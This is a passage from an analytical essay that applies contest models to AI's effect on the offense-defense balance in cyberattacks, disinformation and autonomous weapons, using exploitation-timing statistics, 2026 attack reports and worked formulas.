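The first figure and the last two appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the middle two in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers used a flaw before its patch came out, though some flaws may have been attacked only afterward. For example, the average would also be −7 if attackers first used seven flaws 16 days before their patches and three flaws 14 days after.

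Time-to-exploit depends on defenders as well as attackers. If a developer releases a patch two weeks later but attacks on the flaw still begin on the same day, time-to-exploit is two weeks lower, although the attackers were no faster.

### Why the average fell

Part of the fall in the average comes from a change in the mix of flaws. Security companies usually call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch existed, even if the developer already knew about it. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, zero-days made up 61 to 62 percent of Mandiant's sample in earlier years and 70 percent in 2023. If attackers used zero-days 30 days before the patch on average and other flaws 60 days after it, raising the share of zero-days from 62 to 70 percent would move the overall average from about 4 days after the patch to 3 days before it, even if attackers got no faster at exploiting either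 kind. Mandiant also notes that investigators may have become better at detecting zero-days.

The early figures rest on few cases. For Mandiant's *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers had used 58 percent of them before a patch existed, so zero-days were already the majority when the average time from patch to exploitation was about two months. Some of the others were very old, including one from 2010 that Mandiant first saw attackers use in 2019. A single flaw exploited nine years after its patch would add about 55 days to the average of 60 flaws, unless the analysts excluded it.

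Among flaws that attackers first used after the patch, exploitation shows little sign of speeding up between that study and 2023. The shares that Metrick and colleagues report imply that attackers used at least 29 percent of these flaws within a week of the patch and at least 64 percent within a month. Google's figures for 2023, quoted by the security company StackHawk (2026), are 29 and 56 percent. Both samples are small (about 25 and 41 flaws), and Mandiant found faster exploitation in 2023 than in the two years before. Even so, the drop from 63 days to 5 overstates how much faster attackers became at turning patches into attacks.

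Recent averages also omit attacks that haven't happened yet. StackHawk accepts this but argues that the bias can only pull a figure toward zero. That is wrong for an average that combines attacks before and after the patch. Suppose attackers use seven flaws 16 days before the patch, two flaws 14 days after it and one flaw 500 days after it. The average calculated in the first year is about −9 days, but it rises to about 42 days once the last attack is included.

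### How long do repairs take?

The time defenders take to fix flaws has changed much less. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that Edgescan put the average at 54.8 days in 2025 and described slow repair as an unchanged problem.

Edgescan's average of 55 days covers flaws in general, while Mandiant's average of −7 days covers only flaws that attackers used, so the difference between them doesn't show that attackers have a two-month lead. Attackers never use most flaws, and a sensible defender fixes the dangerous ones first. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix some flaws within three days, depending on factors such as evidence of exploitation and exposure to the internet.

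A fixed repair time also limits what attackers gain from speed. Users who take 55 days to install a patch are safe if attackers need 60 days to write an exploit, but are exposed for 50 days if attackers need only 5. Cutting those 5 days to a few hours adds at most 5 more days of exposure. With repair times like Edgescan's, most of the damage from faster exploitation of patched flaws may therefore have occurred before the newest AI models arrived. Any further damage would then have to come from attacks on more flaws or more victims.

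### How many flaws do attackers use?

Counts of exploited software flaws vary widely by source. In the first half of 2026, CISA's public list gained 82, while the security company Flashpoint counted 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). VulnCheck found 495 in the same period, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), and 884 in all of 2025, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026).

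VulnCheck's count of 495 newly exploited flaws was 10 percent higher than in the previous six months. New CVE entries rose by 45 percent over the same period, so newly exploited flaws fell to 1.4 percent of new entries, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. The lower share could mean that defenders are doing better, but it could also result from AI searches adding thousands of entries for flaws that attackers would never have used. Flashpoint, which compiles its own list, recorded a rise of only 8 percent in disclosed flaws.

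Measures of exploitation speed from the same data conflict. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 percent, and the number exploited within a month stayed at about 200, as in earlier years.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. They had used one of the 126 published flaws traced to Anthropic's searches. Garrity concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect on exploitation, and that the warnings were overblown. That was a fair reading of the data to June, although attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

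The number of zero-days that attackers used also shows no clear trend before 2026. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think that stronger browser security is working but also that attackers have become better at hiding, and a count of detected attacks can't separate the two effects.

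### The Zero Day Clock

The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* reports that the Clock's median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and 4 hours in 2024. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, used the Clock's average of under 20 hours in a briefing on Mythos.

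In a detailed critique, *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) blames most of the apparent collapse on the data. One page of the site defined the end of the interval as confirmed exploitation and another as the availability of an exploit, which can be years apart. The starting date is also unreliable, because a CVE entry may appear long after the public learned of the flaw. An attack that came after the real disclosure but before the CVE entry then looks like a zero-day. The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, counted 89 and Google counted 78. Jericho has an interest in the comparison, but Google's similar count supports it.

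Few organizations systematically recorded exploitation before about 2021, and this alone could produce a steep decline in the median time to exploitation, even if attackers had not become faster. Suppose attackers exploit half of each year's flaws within a week and the other half after three years. Records that start in 2021 include only the slow attacks on flaws from 2018, so the median for 2018 is three years. For flaws from 2025, the slow attacks haven't happened yet, so the median is under a week.

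Zero Day Clock's forecasts also assume that the yearly medians will keep falling. Its method page describes fitting an exponential decay curve to those medians, and such a curve can only fall toward zero, whatever defenders do. According to the same page, publication delays can make attacks look earlier than they were. Exploitation may well be getting faster, since Mandiant's separate series also falls, but the Clock is a poor guide to how much faster.

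### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports from autumn 2026 describe a much sharper change. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen.

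Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026).

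In one such attack, the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's hundreds of AI agents first took control of a victim's system in under four hours, according to *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, and the campaign reached 48 countries. The flaws were already public, so the attacker was racing to exploit them before defenders patched them, not searching for zero-days.

These reports mark a change from 2025, when Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and organizational failures. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that Mandiant didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Mandiant's assessment of 2026 will probably be different.

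### Why more attacks need not mean better odds

A rise in break-ins can come from more attempts, a higher chance of success per attempt, or both. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 5 percent succeed, which gives 50 break-ins. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000 while better defenses cut the success rate to 3 percent, society suffers 300 break-ins, six times as many. A contest model can legitimately measure success by the success rate, which fell in this example, or by the number of break-ins, which rose.

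Almost all public data count only successes, because nobody sees most failed attempts. Attackers' budgets, working hours and computing costs are even harder to observe. A surge like Japan's is therefore strong evidence that victims are worse off, but it can't show whether attackers achieved more with the same effort or just put in more effort.

Totals also change for reasons unrelated to either side's skill. Garrity links much of the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress security companies, which began issuing CVE entries for plugins on a large scale. A change in reporting rules could raise a regulator's total, and one break-in at a shared supplier could produce reports from hundreds of its customers. The number of targets matters too. If break-ins rise by 20 percent while connected systems increase by 30 percent, the average system suffers about 8 percent fewer break-ins.

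Time-to-exploit covers only one way of getting in. In 2025, exploits began 32 percent of the intrusions for which Mandiant could identify the method of entry, while voice phishing (tricking people by telephone) began 11 percent and email phishing 6 percent. An analyst could also choose a series that favors defenders, such as the median time that intruders went unnoticed, which fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). But the fall may partly reflect attackers who need less time, or criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. The median was also slightly lower in 2024, at 11 days.

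### What a real test needs

To estimate a contest success function, an analyst needs both sides' efforts and the outcome for many contests, including failed attacks. The models then become equations that standard statistical methods can fit. For the Tullock form with separate exponents, the equation is

ln(odds) = rA × ln(A) − rD × ln(D) + constant

and for the Hirshleifer form it is

ln(odds) = k × (A − D) + constant

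In the Tullock form, growth favors attackers if rA is larger than rD. Jia and colleagues explain why estimates of such parameters are hard to trust.

Researchers rarely observe effort itself. Studies of war have used troop numbers or casualties as substitutes, and a study of cybersecurity might use budgets. Random errors in these substitutes push the estimated exponents toward zero. Suppose both true exponents are 1, and the analyst measures the defender's effort exactly but the attacker's with random errors whose variance is a quarter of the variance in true effort. If the two sides' efforts are uncorrelated, an ordinary regression would give estimates of about 0.8 for the attacker and 1 for the defender. The analyst would conclude that growth helps defenders when it is actually neutral. Real studies would probably err in the same direction, because attackers hide their efforts and defenders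 publish budgets.

Another problem is that outcomes affect effort. A company that has just had a break-in usually spends more on security, so a simple comparison could show more break-ins at companies that spend more. Jia met the same problem in data on professional basketball, where coaches rest their best players once a game is decided. Jia therefore dropped games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, as well as games near the end of the season, when some teams had little left to play for.

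The data must also include upsets. If one group of contestants beats another every time, the estimate of its advantage grows without limit. For example, if an intelligence agency got into every small firm it tried, we could not estimate how much stronger it was than those firms.

Even good data may not identify the right formula. Jia and colleagues review attempts to choose between the Tullock form, the Hirshleifer form and a relative of the latter based on the normal distribution, and report that the three are practically indistinguishable in data. However, sports teams and similar contestants tend to be closely matched, and the Tullock and Hirshleifer forms give similar results in close contests. With m and k both equal to 1, an attacker with 1.1 units of effort against a defender's 1 wins about 52 percent of the time in either form. With 10 units against 1, it wins 91 percent of the time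 in the Tullock form and 99.99 percent in the Hirshleifer form. If measured, changes in effort as large as those AI can bring would quickly distinguish these two forms.

Distinguishing equal from slightly unequal exponents takes many more observations. With exponents of 1 and 0.8, tenfold growth in both efforts raises an attacker's chance of success from 20 to 28 percent. A researcher would need about 400 recorded attacks from before the growth and 400 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level. If both efforts only doubled, the attacker's chance would rise to about 22 percent, and the researcher would need about 4,900 attacks from each period.

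### What each model predicts

The models do make different predictions about quantities that someone could measure. The table compares them with the data available in December 2026.

| Model | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tullock, with equal growth and exponents | The success rate per attempt stays the same | Untested, because few organizations count failed attempts |
| Tullock, with unequal cost cuts | The success rate rises for the side whose costs fall faster | Attacks are getting cheaper, but nobody has compared this with defenders' costs |
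| Hirshleifer | Clear favorites become almost unbeatable, and falling costs bring in new attackers | Mixed results continue, but the autumn surge fits the entry of new attackers |
| Search for a fixed number of flaws | Zero-days rise and later fall | Between 78 and 100 a year from 2023 to 2025, with no full count for 2026 |
| Queue of unpatched flaws | A few flaws that stay open for a long time account for many of the exploits | Public lists show whether attackers used a flaw, but rarely how often |
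| Bono's model of many systems | Attackers gain most against organizations with many systems and little sharing of signals | Untested |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks are less frequent during the head start | Too few cases, and no comparison group |

In present data, large companies with big security budgets still suffer break-ins, and many companies with weak security escape them. These results count most strongly against the Hirshleifer form with effort measured in raw capability, which predicts that one side will be nearly certain to win after rapid growth.

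The autumn attacks do little to distinguish between the other models. New attackers may have entered because their costs fell below what an attack could earn. Existing attackers may also have made more attempts, as they would in a Tullock contest, or exploited the backlog of flaws that users had not yet patched. Each explanation fits the British agency's description of cheap, persistent attacks that ordinary precautions would stop.

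### Natural experiments

A staged model release could provide better evidence because it changes one side's capability at a time, for reasons that have little to do with recent attacks. If defenders get a new model first, the change in the success rate helps to estimate rD, and the next change, after attackers get the same model some months later, helps to estimate rA. If everyone gets the model on the same day, researchers can estimate only the combined effect.

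Project Glasswing came close to such an experiment. Mosk used it to study repair times, and a similar study could compare how many flaws attackers exploited in the partners' products and in similar products from other companies. If the number fell from 20 to 18 for the partners and rose from 20 to 26 for the others, the simplest estimate would be that early access prevented eight exploited flaws. That estimate would be too high if some attackers switched from the partners' products to the others. Anthropic also didn't choose its partners at random. For the next model, a developer could solve that problem with almost no extra effort by holding a lottery among equally qualified applicants.

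Decoys would give researchers even more control. VulnCheck already keeps real, vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, on the internet. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on them that used 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. A researcher could randomly assign such machines different levels of protection, record every attempt, including failures, and repeat the exercise after each major model release. This would cover automated attacks well, but not attacks by spies who choose their targets carefully.

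Research on the release of exploit code is a precedent for such studies. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* (2026), which uses data from before today's AI models, found that exploitation comes 98 days earlier on average when exploit code appears before the patch. Mandiant, however, found no consistent relationship in 2023 between the publication of an exploit and the time of the first attacks. Causation could also run the other way, because people may publish code for a flaw that already interests attackers. This is less of a problem with model release dates, because developers don't choose them in response to attacks on any particular flaw.

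### Does the balance ever change?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, and the falling cost of DNA sequencing has not brought a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that the balance has been stable because most attackers are also defenders; hackers, for instance, need good security of their own. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from earlier technologies.

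If the cyber balance really has been stable, that would limit how much the exponents in the models could differ. With exponents of 1 for the attacker and 0.8 for the defender, growth of seven orders of magnitude multiplies the attacker's odds by about 25, which would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 86 percent. For the odds to have no more than doubled, the exponents could differ by only about 0.04. But this calculation treats computing power as effort, whereas for most of the period both sides depended mainly on skilled people, who did not become millions of times cheaper. AI can replace some of that skilled work, which is a reason to expect it to have a larger effect than earlier computers had.

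Tabarrok also gives no series of success rates to show that the balance was stable. One reader, christian.r, replied that too little is public about offensive cyber operations for outsiders to judge. Another, Ben Stewart, objected that deaths in war depend on many things besides the ease of attack, and gave cannons, machine guns and tanks as technologies that did shift the balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* adds that a war in which defense is easy can last for years and kill more people, as the First World War did.

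Stable outcomes may also hide large adjustments. The basic Tullock equilibrium predicts a long record of stability if costs fell about equally and both sides invested more effort, but such a record doesn't show what happens when costs fall unequally. The explanation that attackers must also defend themselves has exceptions. Wei Dai noted that it doesn't apply to someone who wants to destroy the world. It applies only weakly to a ransomware gang, which has far fewer systems to protect than its victims.

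In a reply, finm argues that speed favors neither side if every step of attack and defense speeds up equally. But if some defensive step takes a fixed time, a delay that was harmless against slow attacks can become decisive as attacks get faster. Edgescan's unchanged 55 days may be such a delay. If AI shortens it too, the autumn surge may prove temporary. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that a temporary advantage can still do permanent harm, since a conquered state gains nothing if the balance later recovers. Similarly, faster patching in 2027 will not undo the harm to a company whose customer records criminals copied in October.

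## Do the models work for disinformation?

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to mislead. It succeeds only if an audience sees and believes it, whereas a thief who copies a customer database has succeeded regardless of what anyone else thinks. The attacker invests in writers, fake accounts and front organizations. The defender, which may be a government, a newspaper, a social media company or the target of the lie, invests in finding and removing false claims and publicizing the truth.

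How success is defined matters even more for disinformation than for cybersecurity. Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts, each post gets 20 views, and one view in 1,000 changes someone's mind. That makes 20,000 views and 20 changed minds. If AI raises output to 10,000 posts but the accounts' followers still give them only 20,000 views in total, the campaign produces ten times as much content but still changes only 20 minds.

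*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers often have a built-in advantage, partly because accessible tools can produce deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), while countering them takes more coordination. Attackers may well have this advantage in producing deepfakes, but it doesn't follow that the fakes reach or persuade anyone.

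### How evidence persuades an audience

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive contest success functions from the way an audience weighs evidence. Their main example is a trial, but the same reasoning applies to a public dispute. Suppose one side puts effort A into promoting a false claim and the other puts effort D into defending the truth. Their evidence has the values q × A and (1 − q) × D, where q is below one half because true statements are easier to support. The audience starts with some odds that the claim is true and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs:

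new odds = starting odds × (q × A) / ((1 − q) × D)

This is Tullock's formula with m equal to 1 and a fixed handicap for the liar. The general version also includes the audience's bias toward one side's evidence and its sensitivity to evidence, which corresponds to m.

If q is 0.2 and the audience starts undecided, equal efforts by the liar and the defender lead the audience to give the false claim a 20 percent chance of being true. That rises to 50 percent if the liar makes four times the defender's effort, and to 80 percent at 16 times. Multiplying both efforts by ten doesn't change these percentages. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that two litigants can likewise both spend far more on lawyers without changing their chances of winning.

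The outcome also depends on how belief turns into a decision. If people's starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the same formula, without the starting odds, gives the share who end up thinking the claim is more likely true than false. But if everyone starts undecided, the share who accept the claim jumps from nobody to everybody once the liar's effort exceeds four times the defender's.

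Their second derivation leads to a difference instead of a ratio. Each side either finds one convincing piece of evidence or finds nothing. With hA and hD as the two sides' chances of finding it, and s as the strength of the evidence, the simplest version is

p = 1/2 + (s/2) × (hA − hD)

The table is a worked example with s at 0.8.

| | Liar has convincing evidence | Defender has convincing evidence | Chance that the audience accepts the lie |
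|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| AI makes both sides four times as likely to find evidence | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| AI also lets the liar fabricate evidence every time | 100% | 80% | 58% |

Growth in AI capability helps the truthful side as long as true claims remain easier to support than false ones, but it helps the liar once fabricated evidence is as easy to get as real evidence. Which side benefits therefore depends more on how AI changes q, the liar's handicap, than on how much effort AI adds.

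Defenders can also try to change q. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contested Persuasion*, q depends partly on whether independent, well-funded news media filter out false claims. In the ratio example, cutting q from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers belief in the lie from 20 to 10 percent, and the liar would need 2.25 times as much effort to bring it back to 20 percent.

Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) find that in one version of the difference form, each side's best level of spending doesn't depend on what its rival spends. In the formula above, the defender gains the same amount from a given increase in its chance of finding evidence, however active the liar is. A government in this contest would have no reason to spend more in response to a surge in AI-written lies.

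### When the audience suspects forgery

Both derivations assume that the audience takes evidence at face value and doesn't ask who produced it or why. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this as a reasonable approximation and acknowledge that it lets the side with more resources mislead people. The assumption is harder to defend when one side may invent its evidence and everyone knows that doing so is easy.

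Suppose an audience does allow for forgery and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a politician took a bribe. A real recording would surface half the time if the politician took the bribe, and a fake would surface in one case out of 100 if not. When a recording appears, the odds rise fiftyfold, and the audience's belief in the bribe rises to about 51 percent. If AI made fakes so easy to make that one would surface in 25 cases out of 100, the same recording would raise the audience's belief only to about 4 percent.

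Suspicion protects this audience from fakes, but it also makes genuine recordings less convincing. That helps corrupt politicians and any attacker who wants to stop people from believing true reports. Easier forgery therefore harms trusting and suspicious audiences in different ways, and a model that measures success only by belief in false claims leaves out the harm from disbelief in true ones.

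### No fixed stock of lies

The search model's optimistic long-run result depends on exhausting a finite stock of vulnerabilities, but the supply of possible false claims is unlimited. A fact-checker who refutes one story doesn't prevent the next, and a liar can reword the refuted one. People who saw the lie may also never see the correction, so a refutation doesn't work like a patch.

Suppose attackers publish 100 false claims a day and fact-checkers can refute 20. If AI makes both ten times faster, fact-checkers still refute a fifth of the claims, but the number left unanswered rises from 80 to 800. If both sides keep speeding up at the same rate, the gap never starts to close.

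Attackers have fewer routes to a large audience than claims to spread. A country's politicians read a limited number of newspapers, and defenders could conceivably guard most of them. Attackers can set up new outlets and institutes, as Russian operators have done, but these start without readers or a reputation.

### Checking facts and judging appearances

Whether better AI helps the defender depends on what the defender can compare a suspicious item with. For example, if someone circulates a notice that a polling station has moved, a voter or a social media company's AI model can check it against the official list. The list shows whether the notice is true, however convincing it looks, so faster and cheaper checking helps the defender.

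If nobody else recorded a private phone call, the defender can only judge whether a supposed recording of it sounds real. A forger can use an AI model that is better at spotting unnatural speech to find what to correct. If a detector misses one fake in 100, a forger who can run the same detector needs about 100 attempts to produce a fake that passes, which takes little effort when a computer makes the attempts. Once a fake is indistinguishable from a genuine recording, no detector that relies on sound can help.

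Defenders can keep a detector secret or ask developers to put hidden marks in AI output. But *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) reported that users could easily remove existing marks from AI-generated text, and that researchers didn't yet know whether more durable marks would work.

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags when its targets are rare. Suppose it flags 95 percent of posts from influence campaigns and 1 percent of all other posts. If one post in 1,000 comes from a campaign, about 91 percent of the flagged posts are innocent. Detecting AI text is also different from detecting deception, since honest people use AI to write and some propagandists employ human authors.

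People may not check a claim even when they can. Russian operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The schools might have discovered the deception by calling the real authority.

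### How much does AI save a propagandist?

Musser estimated what language models were worth to someone producing social media posts in bulk. From reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda firms, a post written by a person cost about 44 cents on average. With AI, a worker reviews drafts instead of writing them, which Musser assumed to be two to ten times faster. If p is the share of drafts that are usable, then

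cost per usable post = (cost of reviewing a draft + cost of generating it) / p

On average, AI saves money once a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three quarters are usable, it cuts the cost by about two thirds, or roughly $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts.

Monitoring by the developer of a closed model can cancel these savings. Musser assumed that getting around a ban takes half an hour to two hours of work, worth $6.84 on average. With the middle values for the other inputs and three quarters of drafts usable, AI lowers the cost of a post from about 36 cents to 10. A 3 percent chance of detection per draft adds about 27 cents per post, which cancels the saving. Across the range of assumptions, the savings disappear when the chance of detection reaches between 1 and 10 percent per draft.

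Open-weight models weaken this result considerably, because nobody can monitor a model on the propagandist's own computer. If an open-weight model works 90 percent as well as the monitored one, the propagandist switches to it when the chance of detection reaches about 0.2 percent. Monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the campaign's total cost. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, but that probably matters little for writing short posts.

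Yet the Russian and Iranian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026 were still using ChatGPT, and hid their locations to do it. Musser had suggested that propagandists might prefer convenient tools even when others were cheaper. Getting caught can also set an operator back by far more than an hour or two of work. If a fake identity costs $5,000 to build and each detection destroys one, a detection chance of one in 25,000 drafts would cancel the savings in the example above. This risk makes an unmonitored model more attractive, but only to an operator who considers it in advance.

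The estimate covers only the cost of content, and Musser points out that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by 70 percent saves 14 percent overall.

### Can defenders drown out a lie?

A defender can publish more true information instead of removing lies. *A game of information* (Brody, 2026) models two sides that each send the public a stream of information mixed with random noise. Each side chooses its flow rate, which is how clearly the real signal stands out from the noise. The public combines the streams by Bayes' rule but doesn't know that one side has added a constant bias to its stream.

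Let T be the truthful side's flow rate, L the liar's, and r the correlation between the noise in the two streams. The bias then moves the public's beliefs in proportion to

(L − r × T) / (1 − r²)

When r is 0.5 and L is 0.4, this factor is 0.53 if the truthful side sends nothing, 0.27 if it matches the liar's rate, and zero if it sends at twice that rate. Above that, the factor is negative and the lie backfires. It backfires because the two streams share some noise, for instance when both repeat the same rumors. The public can then use the weaker stream to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the stronger one, which also subtracts the lie.

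The remedy works only under some conditions. If the noise in the two streams is negatively correlated, with r at −0.5, raising T from 0 to 1 more than doubles the effect of the lie. Brody finds that the truthful side does best to send nothing in that case. A liar who expects the lie to backfire can also reverse the lie, as the best strategy in the game does. If both sides have the same maximum flow rate, the truthful side can't exceed the rate of a liar at that maximum, although its information still weakens the lie when r is positive.

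The same equations imply that if both flow rates double and the bias stays the same, the real signal moves the public's beliefs (measured as the logarithm of the odds) four times as far and the lie only twice as far. If AI also doubles the bias, the lie's effect quadruples too. Both results assume that the public reads everything and knows how reliable each stream is, apart from the lie. The model also assumes that the liar's stream carries some real information, which a wholly invented news site would not.

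### Reach in practice

AI-written text can persuade people who read it. Musser cites research in which articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, changed readers' opinions on sensitive political issues and, with light editing, could do so better than existing propaganda. But researchers in such experiments give people the articles to read, whereas a propagandist has to find readers.

For several years, most of the campaigns that OpenAI caught failed to reach many people. In May 2024, the company said that AI had helped propagandists write more and make fewer errors, but that their posts hadn't reached large audiences (Michigan Public, 2024). Some of the few real people who responded called the posts fake.

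OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. According to CyberScoop, two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 scored 1 and 2, and one of them blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. The two campaigns in OpenAI's October report scored 4 and 5 and were the first that it considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

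The Iranian campaign allows a comparison between two uses of the same AI model by the same operators. They generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles had a far larger potential audience than the comments, although followers don't necessarily read what an outlet publishes and nobody measured whether the articles changed any beliefs.

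The Russian campaign reached furthest with methods that relied little on AI. After a Polish outlet reported on the Bandera event at a Peruvian school, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The campaign also ran a research center in Latin America, where local employees who apparently didn't know about its Russian connections wrote much of the published material. The operators used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. In those reports, they claimed credit for some events they hadn't caused, so the reports are a poor measure of the campaign's success.

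These cases suggest that attention is scarcer than content. The Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months, at fewer than seven a month, which one person could have written. OpenAI's figures cover only campaigns that used its models and that it caught, so we can't infer from them how campaigns with open-weight models fare. But among the campaigns they cover, reach differed widely despite access to the same AI.

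A Tullock contest can describe competition for attention if effort includes reputation and access to editors as well as the number of posts. If people chose posts at random, a campaign's share of views would equal its share of all posts, and that share wouldn't change if everyone posted ten times as much. But editors, recommendation systems and existing followings determine much of what people see, and an attacker can't copy reputation or access to editors as easily as text.

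AI can still help an attacker acquire them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. The editors were judging appearance, which better AI helps a forger fake, but editors can also check an author's identity. If the outlets had shared the results, seven successful checks could have stopped most of the nearly 100 articles, though not those on sites where anyone can post without review.

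## Do the models work for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after launch without further human decisions. It needs no pilot, and a drone is far easier to copy than a propagandist's reputation, so AI could greatly increase the number of weapons each side can use at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe model how growing numbers affect ground invasions and missile attacks. In their models, growth eventually helps the defender against an invasion but keeps helping the attacker in a missile attack. Drone swarms, which they discuss more briefly, could favor either side.

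### More forces on the same border

In the invasion model, A and D are the sizes of the two armies, and success is the size of the force that breaks through the defender's line. The attacker can strike at any of N points. The defender doesn't know where to expect the attack, so it spreads its army evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker packs as many units as will fit, M, into each point it attacks. To break through, it must outnumber the defenders there by more than B to 1, and it loses B units for each defending unit. If the attacker's army exactly fills A/M points, then

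E[S] = (A/M) × (M − B × D/N)

as long as the result is positive. Otherwise nobody gets through. The table uses 10 points, a required ratio of 2 to 1 and a limit of 1 unit per point.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Force that gets through at each attacked point | Total that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
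| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Once the defender has 5 units, no army can break through, however large, because the attacker can't fit enough units into one place. Just below that level, the army needed to get one unit through grows quickly, from 5 units against 4 defenders to 10 against 4.5.

The result depends on the crowding limit. Soldiers and vehicles packed too closely get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Small robots might pack more densely. If 2 units could fit at each point, an attacker with 5 units would achieve a breakthrough of 2 units against a defender with 5, instead of none, and the defender would need 10 units to seal the border.

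The attacker also depends on surprise. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies deceived the German army into spreading out over many possible landing sites. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and their troops got in each other's way on one crowded beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every site it considered plausible. AI could remove the surprise even if neither force grew. If drones watched the whole border and the defender could move its army in time, an attacker with 1 unit would meet 1 defending unit instead of 0.1, and would fail.

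The model's rule for losses resembles the linear law, the simpler of two laws of combat from Lanchester's work. Under the linear law, units fight one against one, so an army's strength is proportional to its numbers. Under the square law, every unit can fire at any enemy, so strength grows with the square of numbers. If 100 units fight 50 equally good ones to the end, 50 survive under the linear law and about 87 under the square law. Under either law, making both armies ten times larger doesn't change which side wins or what share of its units survives.

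If the border example uses the square law with the same 2 to 1 requirement, the five breakthroughs become about 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 0. The attacker gains more and peaks later, but the defender still seals the border at 5 units. A much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that growth helps the attacker first and the defender later.

### Missiles that get through

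The missile model has no point at which the defender seals the border. An attacker fires A missiles at a warship, and the defender divides D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

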